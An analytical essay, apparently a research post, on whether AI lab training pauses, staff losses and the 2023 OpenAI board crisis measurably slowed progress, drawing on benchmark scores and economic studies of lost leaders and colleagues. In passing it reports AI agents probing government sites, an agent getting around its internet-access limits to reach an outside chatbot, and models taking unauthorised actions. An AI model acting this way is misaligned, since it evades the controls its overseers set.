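| Pause | Length | Expected loss, points | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training and evaluation of its most capable models, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | 11 days | 0.4 | 5.4% |
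| OpenAI, some reinforcement learning, announced in August 2026 | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 5.6% |
| Anthropic, pretraining of its next model, November 2026 to January 2027 | At least 6 weeks | 1.6 | 10% |

Even the stated dates are uncertain. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the September dates in the table, but Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the decision came on 25 September. Counting from that day would nearly halve the pause, to six days. Condon also dates OpenAI's first halt to July, after a cyberattack on the AI start-up Hugging Face. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentioned the two-week pause but did not give its start or end date.

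Anthropic's delay is the largest of the three. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for slowing AI development without stopping it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He is probably right that it matters for rank, since the median frontier model since GPT-4 has led for only about seven weeks. A six-week delay could therefore drop a lab out of the lead and still be far too small for a test against the trend to detect.

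### Why lost days may not equal lost progress

A pause can set a lab back by less time than the pause lasts. OpenAI stopped only some of its work in August. It continued smaller training runs while its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Researchers can also use a pause to analyse earlier results or prepare the next run. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay slowed Anthropic's progress very little.

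A pause can also delay a lab by more than the length of the pause. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* ("OpenAI pauses frontier-model training again"), a 2026 article in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, reports that OpenAI decided not to restart the training run that led to the September pause. In that run, an agent had got around the limits on its internet access and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI planned to begin a new run with more alignment training, so it may have lost some of the work from before the pause as well as the 11 days.

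New safeguards can outlast the pause too. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, that would cut the monitored work by about 17 per cent (1 − 1/1.2). Over six months, that would equal losing 30 days of that work, nearly three times the length of the September pause. OpenAI's total loss may differ, because monitoring doesn't cover all of its computing and progress may not be proportional to computing. But an analyst who counted only the days of the pause could miss the larger loss.

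The dates of the delay also don't reflect the effect of staff transfers. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment projects. If they stay there, progress could slow for much longer than six weeks. The effect on public scores would come late, because the delayed model still has to be trained and tested.

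The assumed pace of 14 points a year may be out of date. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer. If the pace had doubled to 28 points a year, six weeks of progress would equal 3.2 points. That is still less than half the minimum detectable effect of 6.8 points, and faster progress might well make the next model harder to predict.

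### When the release moves but the capability may not

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI therefore had a model that may have been better than its public ones, and its researchers kept what they had learned even though the model wasn't released.

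OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. Suppose GPT-6.1 would otherwise have come out in mid-October and scored 3 points above OpenAI's previous best. The public score would then have been 3 points lower than it should have been for a month. If GPT-6.2 came out when it would have anyway, the loss would have ended with its release. The measured loss would be 3 points at the end of October, zero at the end of November, and 0.25 points when averaged over a year.

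OpenAI may also have given up some capability to make the later model safer. Persistence helps a model finish long tasks, so training it to stop sooner could lower its benchmark scores. Scores alone can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of the training pause, because OpenAI announced the delay while the pause was still in force.

The delay itself is much easier to establish, since OpenAI announced it. Such announcements are valuable evidence of what would have happened otherwise, because they show what the lab had ready and why it didn't release it. But they are incomplete, since a lab can miss a planned date for ordinary reasons and has little reason to announce a delay that makes it look bad.

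### What pooling many shocks could gain

Averaging over n independent shocks with the same effect divides the standard error, and therefore the minimum detectable effect, by √n. The minimum detectable effect is 6.8 points with one shock, 3.4 with four, and 1.7 with sixteen, or about six weeks of progress. Detecting an effect as small as Anthropic's six-week delay would take 18 shocks. Detecting one the size of OpenAI's 11-day pause would take about 260, far more than the industry has had.

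In practice the gain would be smaller because the errors are correlated. If ρ is the correlation between the errors for any two shocks and σ is the standard error for one, the standard error of the average is

σ × √[(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n].

With a ρ of 0.2, sixteen shocks provide as much information as four independent ones. Adding more shocks could not bring the minimum detectable effect below about 3 points, or two and a half months.

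One reason to expect correlation is that the scores come from the same benchmarks and Epoch AI estimates them jointly. Another is that many of the best-known shocks happened at OpenAI, often close enough together to affect the same releases. Different labs also react to the same events. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and had put pretraining researchers on safeguards and security. OpenAI had announced its own pause two weeks earlier.

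The shocks also differ from one another, since some may slow a lab down and others speed it up. If half the shocks in a sample set the lab back 3 points and the other half moved it ahead 3, the average effect would be zero even though every shock had an effect. This variation also adds noise to an estimate of the average effect of shocks in general. If true effects have a standard deviation of 3 points around their average, the minimum detectable effect with sixteen independent shocks rises from 1.7 points to 2.7. An analyst could pool only shocks of one kind, but that leaves fewer of them, and deciding which ones belong together may involve guessing their effects first.

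### Many tests and a few false findings

Instead of pooling, an analyst might test every shock separately and report the striking results. Take ten shocks and four outcomes for each, say release timing, ECI score, time horizon and staff departures. That makes 40 tests. If none of the shocks had any effect, the analyst should still expect two significant results at the 5 per cent threshold. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be

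1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87 per cent.

Correlation between the tests usually lowers this chance, but it doesn't change the expected number of false findings.

Low power makes the problem worse. Suppose there is a real delay of two months in ten of the 40 tests, and each of those ten has the 16 per cent chance of detecting it calculated above. The analyst should expect 1.6 true findings from those ten and 1.5 false ones from the other 30. Almost half of the significant results would then be false, and most of the true ones would overstate the delay.

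The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. With 40 tests, each needs a p-value below 0.00125, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 6.8 points to 9.9, or more than eight months. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to a chosen level, q. The analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank i whose p-value is at most q × i/m, and reports every result up to that rank. With 40 tests and a q of 10 per cent, a single finding needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, but the four smallest p-values all qualify if the largest of them is at most 0.01. A synthetic control with eight labs can't meet either standard because its smallest possible placebo p-value is 0.125.

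These corrections work only if the analyst counts every test, including unpublished ones. Each variation of a test counts too. In the synthetic control for Meta, ending the comparison one day later turned a large loss into a large gain. An analyst who tried both end dates and reported only one would have run two tests.

### What to fix in advance

Preregistration means publishing the plan of a study before seeing the results. For a governance shock, the plan should fix at least:

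- which events count as shocks, and how to date them
- the main outcome, and what counts as a release
- the comparison labs or trend, and the rule for dropping a lab that has its own shock
- the end date, and which copy of the ECI data to use
- whether the test is for a slowdown, a speed-up or either
- the smallest effect worth detecting, and the chance of detecting it

A test for a slowdown alone can detect a smaller effect than a test for a change in either direction. It needs an estimate only 1.645 standard errors below zero, which reduces the minimum detectable effect in June 2026 from 6.8 points to 6.0. This gain is valid only if the analyst chooses the direction before seeing the score, because choosing it afterwards raises the real false-alarm rate to 10 per cent.

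Preregistration offers less protection when the shock has already happened, because anyone who follows the industry knows roughly which labs fell behind and can write rules that favour the expected answer. A better approach is to write general rules now and apply them to the next shock, whichever lab it hits.

Anthropic's delay would be a good trial, because the lab doesn't plan to start pretraining until January 2027. Anthropic may never say which public model came from the delayed run, so the plan should specify a date instead of a model. It could take Anthropic's best score on 31 December 2027 from the first copy of Epoch AI's data released after that date, and compare it with a prediction from data published before the delay. The plan should also state the expected loss of 1.6 points and the chance of detecting it, which is at most about 10 per cent. Because that chance is so low, I would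 register the estimate and its interval as the main result, and would not treat a non-significant result as evidence that the delay caused no loss.

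## What losing leaders and colleagues did in other settings

A test on a single lab can reliably detect only a large effect, so it helps to know how large an effect to expect. Economists have studied what happened after leaders and researchers died, fell ill or lost their posts for reasons unrelated to how their work was going. These studies avoid a problem with many governance shocks at AI labs, where poor results may have caused the shock.

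### Leaders

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. They left out assassinations, which may reflect a country's troubles. For each death, they compared average economic growth in the five years before and the five years after.

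On average, growth hardly changed. But that would be true even if leaders mattered a great deal, as long as successors were better about as often as they were worse. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were more spread out than usual. With Z deaths, T years on each side and σᵢ as the normal year-to-year variation in country i's growth, their statistic is

J = (1/Z) × Σ (change in growthᵢ)² ÷ (2σᵢ²/T).

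J should be about 1 if leaders make no difference, but it was 1.31. If successive leaders are no more alike than any two leaders, the effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average is √[(J − 1)σ²/T]. With a typical σ of 6 percentage points and a T of 5, that is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. The effect was 2.1 points for autocrats alone, while the deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Shifting the dates of the deaths five or six years earlier also produced no effect, which supports the design.

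The result is much weaker evidence about any one leader. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimated individual leaders' contributions to growth and found that few were statistically significant. Decades of national accounts usually can't show whether one president was good for growth, so a few model releases are unlikely to show whether one chief executive was good for a lab's progress.

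Jones and Olken's test could still be useful for a pool of governance shocks whose effects cancel out when averaged. Suppose the true effects are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 ECI points. With the standard error of about 2.4 points from June 2026, J would be about 1 + (3/2.4)², or 2.5. Fourteen independent shocks would then be enough to detect the extra spread four times in five. But the analyst has to know how much labs' scores normally vary, and one who underestimates this will find an "effect" around any set of dates.

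A chief executive's illness is a closer parallel to a dismissal that the board soon reverses, because the executive usually comes back. Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched hospital records to 12,753 Danish firms from 1996 to 2012. A ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive reduced operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8 per cent of its average level. Stays by other senior managers had about half that effect. The effects were significant in fast-growing firms and in industries with highly educated employees, and AI labs fit both descriptions. They were also large in firms without boards, which fits Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter more when fewer people can overrule them.

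Bennedsen and colleagues found similar results when they used only diagnoses that doctors don't associate with stress, which they did to address the possibility that failing firms make their chief executives ill. The results were also similar when they used only the deadliest diseases, for which nobody would put off treatment until business was slow.

The estimate is easy to misapply because people who go into hospital miss far more days of work than they spend there. Danish employees who spent four to six days in hospital were absent for 39 days that year, compared with 7 for those with no hospital stay. A ten-day stay therefore probably means more than 32 extra days away. If the loss is proportional to days missed, Altman's five-day absence from OpenAI would have cost less than 1 per cent of a year's profit at an average firm. Any larger effect of the crisis would have to come from something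 other than his absence, such as the reaction of staff and investors.

Losing a chief executive can also help a firm. Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found that the deaths of old chief executives tended to raise shareholder value, and that the market's reaction to a death predicted changes in the firm's operating performance. A forecast that a lab will fall behind because it lost its leader therefore needs evidence that this leader was better than the likely successor.

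### Close collaborators

Studies of researchers who lost a colleague provide evidence on the loss of know-how. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied the co-authors of 112 leading life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and compared them with similar co-authors of leading scientists who had not died. After the death, the co-authors' publications, weighted by how often other papers cite the journals, fell by 5 to 8 per cent relative to the comparison group. The gap became statistically significant only after three or four years, and it never closed.

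Co-authors who worked on topics most similar to the star's lost about 12 per cent, while those at the star's institution lost no more than those elsewhere. Azoulay and colleagues infer that the stars had been a source of ideas. They call their case circumstantial, and many of their comparisons between kinds of co-author are too imprecise to settle the matter. Still, they found no sign that co-authors lost more when the star had influence over research grants.

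Most people who leave an AI lab aren't stars, so the results for ordinary inventors may be a better guide. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to study 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They compared 14,150 surviving co-inventors with 13,350 similar inventors whose co-inventors had lived. After eight years, the death had reduced the survivors' citation-weighted patents by 15 per cent and their earnings by 4 per cent.

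Much of this loss was joint work that could no longer happen. The survivors' patent count fell by an average of about 9 per cent over the years after the death, but by only 3 per cent when Jaravel and colleagues left out patents shared with the person who died. The loss was also larger for pairs who had worked together for longer. This suggests that collaborators become more valuable to each other as they work together, so hiring an equally talented stranger doesn't immediately make up for the loss.

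Inventors at the same firm who had never shared a patent with the dead inventor produced slightly more patents after the death, perhaps because they gained promotions or resources. The firm may still have produced fewer patents overall, because a count of colleagues' patents leaves out those the dead inventor would have produced. Firms can also hire replacements, which would hide some of the harm to colleagues.

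*Teams and Bankruptcy* (Baghai, Silva and Ye) found that inventors who depended on their teams produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. But inventors who had worked together often moved to a new firm together, and those who did became more productive. A group leaving an AI lab together could therefore hurt the lab more, and help the group's next employer more, than the same number of unrelated departures.

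### The same dismissals, seen from three sides

The Nazi government's dismissal of scientists from German universities, which began in 1933, shows how much the estimated effect of losing colleagues depends on whose output the analyst measures. *Peer Effects in Science* (Waldinger, 2009) followed physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. It found that professors who kept their posts did not become less productive when their own department lost good people, but that the quality of their co-authors, wherever they worked, strongly affected their productivity. Jaravel and colleagues cite Waldinger's later estimate that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a researcher's publications by 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry.

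Doctoral students' outcomes did depend on the quality of their department. Waldinger (2010) found in *Quality Matters* that raising the quality of a mathematics faculty by one standard deviation made its doctoral students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 percentage points more likely to become full professors.

Losing people also reduced the output of whole departments. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) found that losing 10 per cent of a department's human capital reduced its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and that the decline persisted. Losing 10 per cent of its physical capital to wartime bombing reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the departments recovered. *War and Science in Ukraine* similarly attributes most of the recent fall in Ukrainian research output to the loss of people.

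These results are compatible. If a department has ten equally productive professors and one leaves, its output falls by 10 per cent even if the other nine carry on as before. If the university then hires someone weaker, part of the loss becomes permanent. An analyst who interviewed only the nine who stayed could miss this loss.

The main doubt about applying this evidence comes from its setting. The dismissals came with a dictatorship and then a war, which disrupted German science in many other ways. Comparing departments that lost many people with those that lost few accounts for disruption that affected them equally, but not for disruption that was worse in the departments that lost more people.

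Other researchers can gain from such losses. Moser, Voena and Waldinger found in *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention* that patenting by American inventors rose by 31 per cent in the émigrés' fields, mainly because new researchers entered those fields. Organizations and Markets' *Azoulay on Star Scientists* (2015) describes a follow-up to the study of star deaths, which found that the stars' collaborators published much less in the affected fields but other scientists published 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The loss to one group of researchers is therefore a poor measure of the loss to the field.

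### Mozilla's layoffs and the Rust language

The study closest in design to an event study of one lab is about software. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, developed the programming language Rust and paid some of its maintainers. On 11 August 2020 it laid off many of them because its revenue was under pressure, not because Rust was doing badly. In *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, Németh and Wachs (2025) fitted an interrupted time series to 110 weeks of contributions to Rust projects.

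Weekly commits (individual changes to code) immediately fell by 9 per cent, and their growth slowed from about 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a week. After 20 weeks, commits were about 19 per cent below the earlier trend. Mozilla's developers had made only 1.1 per cent of commits in the first half of 2020, so their absence can't explain the fall. Their contributions dropped by roughly half but recovered within those 20 weeks.

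The clearest damage was to recruitment. After 20 weeks, the numbers of new developers and new projects were both more than 20 per cent below trend. The numbers of people leaving and projects abandoned did not clearly change. The estimate for people leaving rules out an immediate rise of more than about 5 per cent, but not a slower one. Németh and Wachs conclude that Mozilla's support had reassured outsiders that Rust would last, and that newcomers hesitated once that support was gone.

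Németh and Wachs also found that developers with only distant links to Mozilla's staff cut back more than direct collaborators did. Part of this difference may be ordinary turnover. Each group contains only people who were active before the layoffs, and casual contributors probably drift away faster than committed ones in any period. Jaravel and colleagues used a comparison group to remove this kind of drift, but Németh and Wachs compared each group with its own past.

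The lack of a comparison language for this single event is a larger source of doubt. The trend before the layoffs includes the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when programmers stuck at home may have been unusually active. If their activity then returned to normal in the autumn, the drop would look like an effect of the layoffs.

### Typical size and delay

Four of these studies give effects as percentages, so they can be roughly converted to effects on a lab's progress. The conversion in the last column of the table is based on the assumption that progress slows by the same percentage from a pace of 14 ECI points a year.

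| Study | Effect | When it appeared | Equivalent loss after a year, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bennedsen and colleagues | Profitability down 5.8% for ten days in hospital | During the illness | 0.8 |
| Azoulay and colleagues | Co-authors' publications down 5 to 8% | Clear after three or four years | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| Jaravel and colleagues | Co-inventors' cited patents down 15% | Gradually, over eight years | 2.1 |
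| Németh and Wachs | Commits down 9%, then slower growth | At once | 1.3 |

All of these losses are far below 6.8 points, the smallest loss that a test against the frontier trend could usually detect in mid-2026. To lose 6.8 points in a year, a lab would have to progress at about half its normal pace. An 8 per cent slowdown would take six years to become detectable, even if predictions six years ahead were as precise as predictions of the next model.

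Even these figures are probably too high for the loss of one researcher, because they are calculated as if everyone at the lab were a close collaborator. Suppose 50 of a lab's 1,000 researchers worked closely with the person who left, and each becomes 8 per cent less productive. The lab's output falls by 0.4 per cent, or less than 0.1 points a year, plus whatever the person would have contributed directly. If 100 of the 1,000 leave and everyone who stays becomes 8 per cent less productive, output falls by 17 per cent (1 − 0.9 × 0.92). The lab would then gain 2.4 fewer points in a year, which is about two months of progress.

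The delay depends on what the lab loses. Losing a leader's attention or a sponsor's support had quick effects, while losing a collaborator took years to show. But Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline after losing a collaborator was gradual mainly in fields where one patent takes a long time to lead to another. Azoulay and colleagues point out that a typical grant lasts three to five years, so a scientist may not feel a star collaborator's absence until applying for the next grant. AI labs start new projects much more often, so the effect should appear sooner, probably in the first models whose main training begins after the departures.

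The studies disagree most about who is affected. Losing an expert mainly affects their direct collaborators, while losing a leader or sponsor can affect the whole organisation. New entrants seem especially sensitive. Rust attracted fewer of them, German doctoral students did worse in weakened departments, and the émigrés increased American invention mostly by drawing in new people. A lab could therefore keep nearly all its staff after a governance shock and still suffer because its best candidates go elsewhere. Retention figures would not show this, so an analyst should also count arrivals and preferably find out which job offers candidates turned down.

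### How well this carries over to AI labs

Patent teams most often had two or three inventors, whereas Meta's Llama 3 paper listed 533 people. One departure should matter much less in a team that large, unless the person was among the few who understood how the whole system fitted together. Most of the studies also concern isolated losses, but after a governance shock, several people with that understanding may leave at once, and there may be nobody left to train their replacements.

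Computing power probably makes the loss of staff less damaging. As a simple illustration, suppose progress is proportional to

staff^a × computing^(1 − a).

If a is 0.3, losing 10 per cent of the staff slows progress by about 3 per cent. If a is 1, and only people matter, it slows progress by 10 per cent. Nobody knows the right value for an AI lab, but it is probably lower than for a German mathematics department in 1933. In the same formula, a lower value makes losing computing power more serious. The recovery of the bombed departments suggests that such a loss needn't be permanent if someone pays to rebuild, but a lab can't count on that funding if the shock also frightened its investors.

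Ideas that spread quickly should help a lab that loses people, because the lab can read published work, study rivals' products and hire replacements who know the same methods. Losing a source of ideas, which Azoulay and colleagues thought explained their result, should therefore do less harm. This protection is weaker for methods that labs keep secret. Unlike a scientist who dies, a researcher who leaves can also take those methods to a rival or come back later. Studies of deaths may therefore overstate how long a loss lasts and understate how much it changes the lab's rank.

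None of these studies covers a workplace where AI systems do part of the research. If the systems mostly write code and run experiments, a lab that loses engineers can give their tasks to the systems, and it should lose less output than the older evidence suggests. But the people who decide what the systems work on would then influence a larger share of the lab's output. Losing one of them could do more damage than losing a star scientist did in these studies, at least until someone equally good took over. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the systems can also help decide what to work on.

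The evidence suggests that losing one senior person would usually set a lab back by less than 1 point over the following year, and might not set it back at all. Losing a tenth of its researchers might set it back by between 0.4 points, if computing matters most and the remaining staff are unaffected, and 2.4 points, if only people matter and everyone who stays becomes 8 per cent less productive. That is about 11 days to two months of progress. These ranges do not cover a walkout by most of the staff or a large cut in computing power, and none of the studies offers a close parallel to either.

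## OpenAI after the November 2023 board crisis

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days the board agreed to reinstate him. Researchers can therefore observe what happened after a lab nearly lost its leadership, but not what would have happened if the dismissal had lasted.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November, OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Besides Altman and its chairman, Greg Brockman, the board consisted of the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. These four also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit the company the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report of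 three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

Murati tried to bring Altman back while she was in charge. Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, replaced her on Sunday 19 November, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*. Early on Monday, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new research team, Robison (2023) reported in *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella hires ousted OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they would leave if Altman did not return, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.

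OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman's return late on 21 November in San Francisco (22 November on the east coast). Fortune (2023) listed the new board: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Altman formally returned on 29 November, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. A law firm's review of the dismissal ran until early March 2024, so the crisis probably took up some of the managers' time for much longer than five days.

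### Why the board acted

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, sworn testimony from October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirms that he sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of pitting executives against one another. He says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the directors were no longer obviously friendly with Altman. He calls the process rushed and blames the board's inexperience. Most of his screenshots came from Murati, and he did not check her information with several of the people it concerned.

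At the 2026 trial, Toner testified that there was no single cause, citing Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to the board's oversight (Fortune, 2026). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the reporter Keach Hagey, reports, for example, that Altman told the board a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one. In testimony reported by California Insider, Altman denied trying to deceive the board. The jury didn't settle the matter because it found that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

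None of these witnesses blamed the dismissal on a disappointing model. OpenAI had the highest-scoring model in the world, so there was no reason to expect its next model to rebound from an unusually bad result. In that respect, the dismissal is a better test of a governance shock's effect than a reorganisation that follows a failed release.

The period before the dismissal is a poor baseline. Sutskever's memo claimed that Altman's conduct was already reducing trust and productivity at the company. If that is right, the conflict may have been slowing OpenAI's work well before November 2023, and an event study that treats the preceding months as normal would then understate the damage. An analyst who went back a full year, to before Sutskever was considering the removal, would reach November 2022, which predates both GPT-4's release and the start of Epoch AI's data.

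### How close OpenAI came to breaking up

Several people with different interests have testified that OpenAI was in serious danger. Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, said the company was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Sutskever said he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way, and that he signed the letter supporting Altman's return to keep the company from being destroyed. According to Hagey, the executives told the directors at one meeting that they had 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, or the executive team would quit.

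The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, under Anthropic's leadership. Sutskever recalls that the proposal came up over the first weekend, that the other directors were much more supportive than he was, and that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. A merger would have replaced OpenAI's leadership and also absorbed its closest rival, leaving no obvious lab to compare it with.

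Microsoft made the threat of a walkout more credible. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, feared employees would leave en masse and wanted to keep them from joining Google or Musk's xAI or founding a new company, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Within 24 hours of the dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire them, The American Bazaar reported. Siegler quotes text messages in which Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, put the cost of paying employees for their equity at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The $25 billion works out to about $32 million for each of 770 people and is almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI.

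Signing the employee letter that threatened resignations is weak evidence that someone would have left. Signing carried little risk if everyone did it, and the letter was meant to bring Altman back so that nobody had to leave. Employees also had a financial reason to sign, because a pending share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion depended on the company surviving. The sale later went ahead.

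A walkout might also have hurt OpenAI much more than it slowed frontier AI development. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing, and Nadella testified that the technology would not simply disappear if OpenAI collapsed. If most of the researchers had moved to Microsoft together, they might have resumed work within months. OpenAI's progress would have stalled, but the public might have waited only slightly longer for a better model.

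OpenAI's later releases can't show how much delay the dismissal risked, because they reflect only what happened. Suppose the dismissal had a one in three chance of breaking up the company, and a break-up would have delayed its next model by a year. The expected delay on 17 November would have been four months, even though the company stayed together and the actual delay could have been zero. A board considering a similar dismissal should care about the expected delay.

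### The late GPT Store

The best-documented delay after the crisis was to a product rather than a model. On 6 November 2023, OpenAI launched GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise, and promised a store for them "later this month" (*Introducing GPTs*, 2023). The store opened on 10 January 2024.

OpenAI gave two explanations for delaying its GPT store. In a newsletter quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI delays GPT store, but "other great updates" will come sooner*, the company said that "a few unexpected things have been keeping us busy", which most readers took to mean the crisis. In an internal memo described in Reuters' *OpenAI delays launch of custom GPT store to early 2024* (2023), it said it was still improving the custom GPTs in response to customer feedback. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI first moved the opening to December, and then to January.

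The store had not opened by the day of the dismissal. If OpenAI would otherwise have kept its promise, the store would have opened between 18 and 30 November, so the delay was between 41 and 53 days. Even if all work on the store had stopped from the dismissal until Altman's formal return, that would explain only 12 days of the delay.

The rest of the delay could be an indirect effect of the crisis, for instance if managers needed weeks to catch up on decisions. The Christmas holidays also fell in this period, and OpenAI may have needed more time anyway. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had created more than 3 million custom versions of ChatGPT by the opening, and the company had set up a new system of human and automated review to check them. OpenAI might have discovered in late November that it couldn't open the store safely without such a system.

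The crisis probably caused part of the GPT Store's delay, because OpenAI blamed unexpected events and had stated a launch date only eleven days before the dismissal. Evidence of what a lab had planned before a governance shock is rarely this clear. But we don't know how much of the delay the crisis caused, and a late store doesn't affect OpenAI's ECI score.

### Model releases before and after

The table lists OpenAI's releases from GPT-4 to the end of 2024 that have scores in Epoch AI's September 2026 data. The date for GPT-4 Turbo is November 2023, when OpenAI first made it available. Each row's gap is the time since the release in the row above.

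| Date | Release | ECI | Gap, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | |
| 13 June 2023 | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo updates | 121.9 and 113.0 | 91 |
| 6 November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo update | 126.0 and 118.2 | 146 |
| 25 January 2024 | GPT-3.5 Turbo update | 114.3 | 80 |
| 9 April 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo update | 127.6 | 75 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 34 |
| 18 July 2024 | GPT-4o mini | 126.9 | 66 |
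| 6 August 2024 | GPT-4o update | 129.1 | 19 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview and o1-mini | 135.8 and 136.6 | 37 |
| 20 November 2024 | GPT-4o update | 129.4 | 69 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 27 |

The crisis fell in an 80-day gap between releases, which was shorter than both earlier gaps. The seven later gaps averaged 47 days. By this count, OpenAI released models faster after the crisis, but much of the increase came from small models and updates.

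Counting only new flagship models gives a less dramatic result. OpenAI took 104 days to get from ChatGPT (30 November 2022) to GPT-4, and 237 days to get from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. The crisis fell in the next gap, the 189 days between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and o1-preview followed 122 days after GPT-4o. The 189-day gap is close to the average of the two before it, 170 days.

These dates can't rule out a short delay. If the crisis delayed GPT-4o by six weeks, the gap would otherwise have been 147 days, which also falls between the two earlier gaps of 104 and 237 days. Because those gaps differ so much, the earlier section's calculation puts the minimum detectable delay at more than ten months. Even that is optimistic, because two gaps give a very poor estimate of how much OpenAI's gaps normally vary.

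### When OpenAI lost its lead

On 29 February 2024, 104 days after the dismissal, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 by 0.3 points, with a score of 126.5. If the errors in the two scores are independent and roughly normal, there is only about a 54 per cent chance that Claude 3 Opus was really the better model.

OpenAI's public models had stopped improving long before the crisis. The company set no new best score for 392 days, between GPT-4 in March 2023 and the April 2024 update of GPT-4 Turbo, and 248 of those days had passed by 17 November. A large model usually takes months to train and test, so Anthropic was probably well into its work on Claude 3 Opus by then.

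GPT-4 was also unusually good for its time. It scored about 3 points above Epoch AI's trend line for non-reasoning models, and the trend line did not reach GPT-4's score until mid-September 2023. An average frontier model released that autumn would have beaten it. On this view, OpenAI was already due a better model two months before the dismissal, and the loss of its lead was partly a return to the trend.

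A fairly short delay could still have lost OpenAI the lead in February. The April update scored 127.6, enough to beat Claude 3 Opus, but came out 40 days later. The crisis may have delayed the GPT Store by 41 to 53 days. If it delayed the update by as long, then without the crisis OpenAI would have released the update between 16 and 28 February, and Claude 3 Opus would never have held the record. There is no evidence that the update was late, and launching a store is quite different from finishing a model. Even so, the order of two releases can depend on a delay far too small to detect in either lab's record.

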